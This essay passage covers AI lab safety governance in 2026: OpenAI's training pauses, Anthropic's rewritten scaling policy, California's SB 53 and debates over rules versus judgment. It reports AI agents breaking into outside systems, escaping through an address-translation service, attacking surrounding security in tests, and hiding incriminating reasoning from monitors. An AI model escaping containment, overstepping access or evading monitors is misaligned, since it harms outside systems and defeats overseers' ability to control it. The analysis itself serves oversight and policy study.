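| Late July | After its agents break into Hugging Face, OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for a coming model, Astra, and stops Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security controls |
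| August 18 | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |
| September 20 | An agent under test reaches a public chatbot without permission, and OpenAI pauses training again |

The hold therefore came before the confirmed rating, and it had ended by the time OpenAI announced that rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face break-in and the preliminary evidence about Astra, so we cannot tell what effect either would have had alone. The threshold's effect is clearest in a step described in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026): OpenAI stopped some work on Astra the day after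 concluding that it might be Critical, although Astra had played no part in the break-in.

At OpenAI, the same people wrote the rule, decided when it applied and judged whether the company had met it. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint an internal advisory group for one-year terms, and it makes recommendations but cannot block anything. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, when Astra was already at or near the Critical level.

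The halt was also easy to end, because OpenAI only had to specify safeguards that met a standard it would define itself. It went further, isolating its test environments and extending its monitoring, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra went on sale 27 days after the first warning.

The second escape came less than three weeks later. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the agent had no permission to use the internet but found a way to send questions out through the service that translates web addresses. OpenAI admitted a gap in its network controls. Both of its general pauses in training, in July and September, followed an escape rather than a test score.

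One of the smaller rules from that summer would help the engineer more than the threshold would. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the activity, even if they haven't shown that anything is wrong. A similar rule for the failed test would delay the launch unless somebody could show before a deadline that the sensor was faulty.

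### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, the policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that structure in February 2026, before its models had reached the highest levels.

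Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Third, one company might not be able to build the protections for the top levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

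The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. Anthropic will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

Anthropic argues that it could have kept the old structure by defining the top levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. That is a fair point, since a quiet reinterpretation would have been harder to notice. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that critics should judge each change on its merits. Its author would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if every later change were going to be treated as a betrayal.

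A promise to stop matters only when stopping requires a real sacrifice, which is also when whoever made the promise has the best reasons to revise it. Two of Anthropic's three reasons for revising its policy, slow governments and protections that one company could not achieve alone, describe the situation in which a promise to pause would have mattered most. The old policy did have some effect. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025, but the company could afford those protections.

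An employee who wants to cite the policy also has to know which version applies. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Some of the changes may be minor.

Anthropic then paused some AI training anyway, as Nolan (2026) reported in early September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had described how Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems after accidentally receiving internet access during tests. A company with a written halt rule and a company that had loosened its own both paused after accidents, which suggests that the written rules mattered less than the alarm the accidents caused.

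OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are stricter than an engineer's private feeling that someone worse will build the technology otherwise, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

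### California's law and the White House promises

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes it harder to break such rules quietly. Large AI developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The law therefore forbids a lab from ignoring its own threshold but lets it weaken the threshold if it publishes the change and a justification.

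The law also bars developers from retaliating against some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which means roughly an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported and brief directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

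These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer at a lab who comes across a failed test may not be covered and may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of recipients also leaves out private evaluators such as METR, so the protections might not have helped the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn.

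Federal commitments are newer and looser. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should check. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, as the word "hire" suggests, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced false readings in Gujarat. A government body could instead assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work.

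### The case against rules

Rules lag behind the risks they are meant to control. Before the July break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools, so its staff could have followed the monitoring rules exactly and still left a gap. OpenAI closed some gaps with new rules in August, but an agent found another in September.

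Following a rule can also be fatal. When the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, many workers gathered in the accommodation block to wait for rescue, as they had been trained to do in an emergency. Smoke in the block killed most of the 167 people who died, while some workers who ignored the instructions and jumped into the sea survived.

The subtler objection is that rules replace judgment. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli daycare centers that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting seem to have decided that they were now paying for the time. An engineer with a checklist may similarly stop asking whether the product is safe and check only that the list is complete.

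Defenders of rules can accept all of this and still want a rule for the failed test. The engineer's judgment is least reliable that afternoon, with a bonus at stake, a tired team and a plausible story about the sensor. The people who wrote the rule months earlier had none of those pressures. Defenders can also treat the rule as a minimum, so that the engineer may stop the launch for reasons no rule mentions but may not continue it when the rule requires a stop.

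Rules need an exception for real emergencies, and aviation offers a sensible model. An American pilot may break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires, but must explain it in writing if the regulator asks. For a product launch, the equivalent would be a written override by a named person who gains nothing from the launch date. The company could then review a year's overrides together to see whether staff were using judgment or routinely avoiding the rule.

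### When no employee makes the choice

AI systems now write most of the leading labs' code, so employees are involved in fewer risk decisions. An AI agent may run the test, read the log and mark the result. A lab has no obvious way to influence the agent through bonuses, dismissal or colleagues' disapproval, and a mission statement can affect its decisions only if someone puts the text into its training or instructions.

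Logs, isolation and automatic stops still work on an agent. OpenAI also tries to train models to respect limits. It tested whether they would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving the hardest hacking tasks it set. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the September escape happened after OpenAI published those results, and laboratory scores don't guarantee how a model will behave, just as questionnaires don't guarantee how an employee will.

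The decision left to people is often how to respond to an alert, with half an hour to work out whether it is real. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers, so a lab in a hurry could be tempted to cut it. Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.
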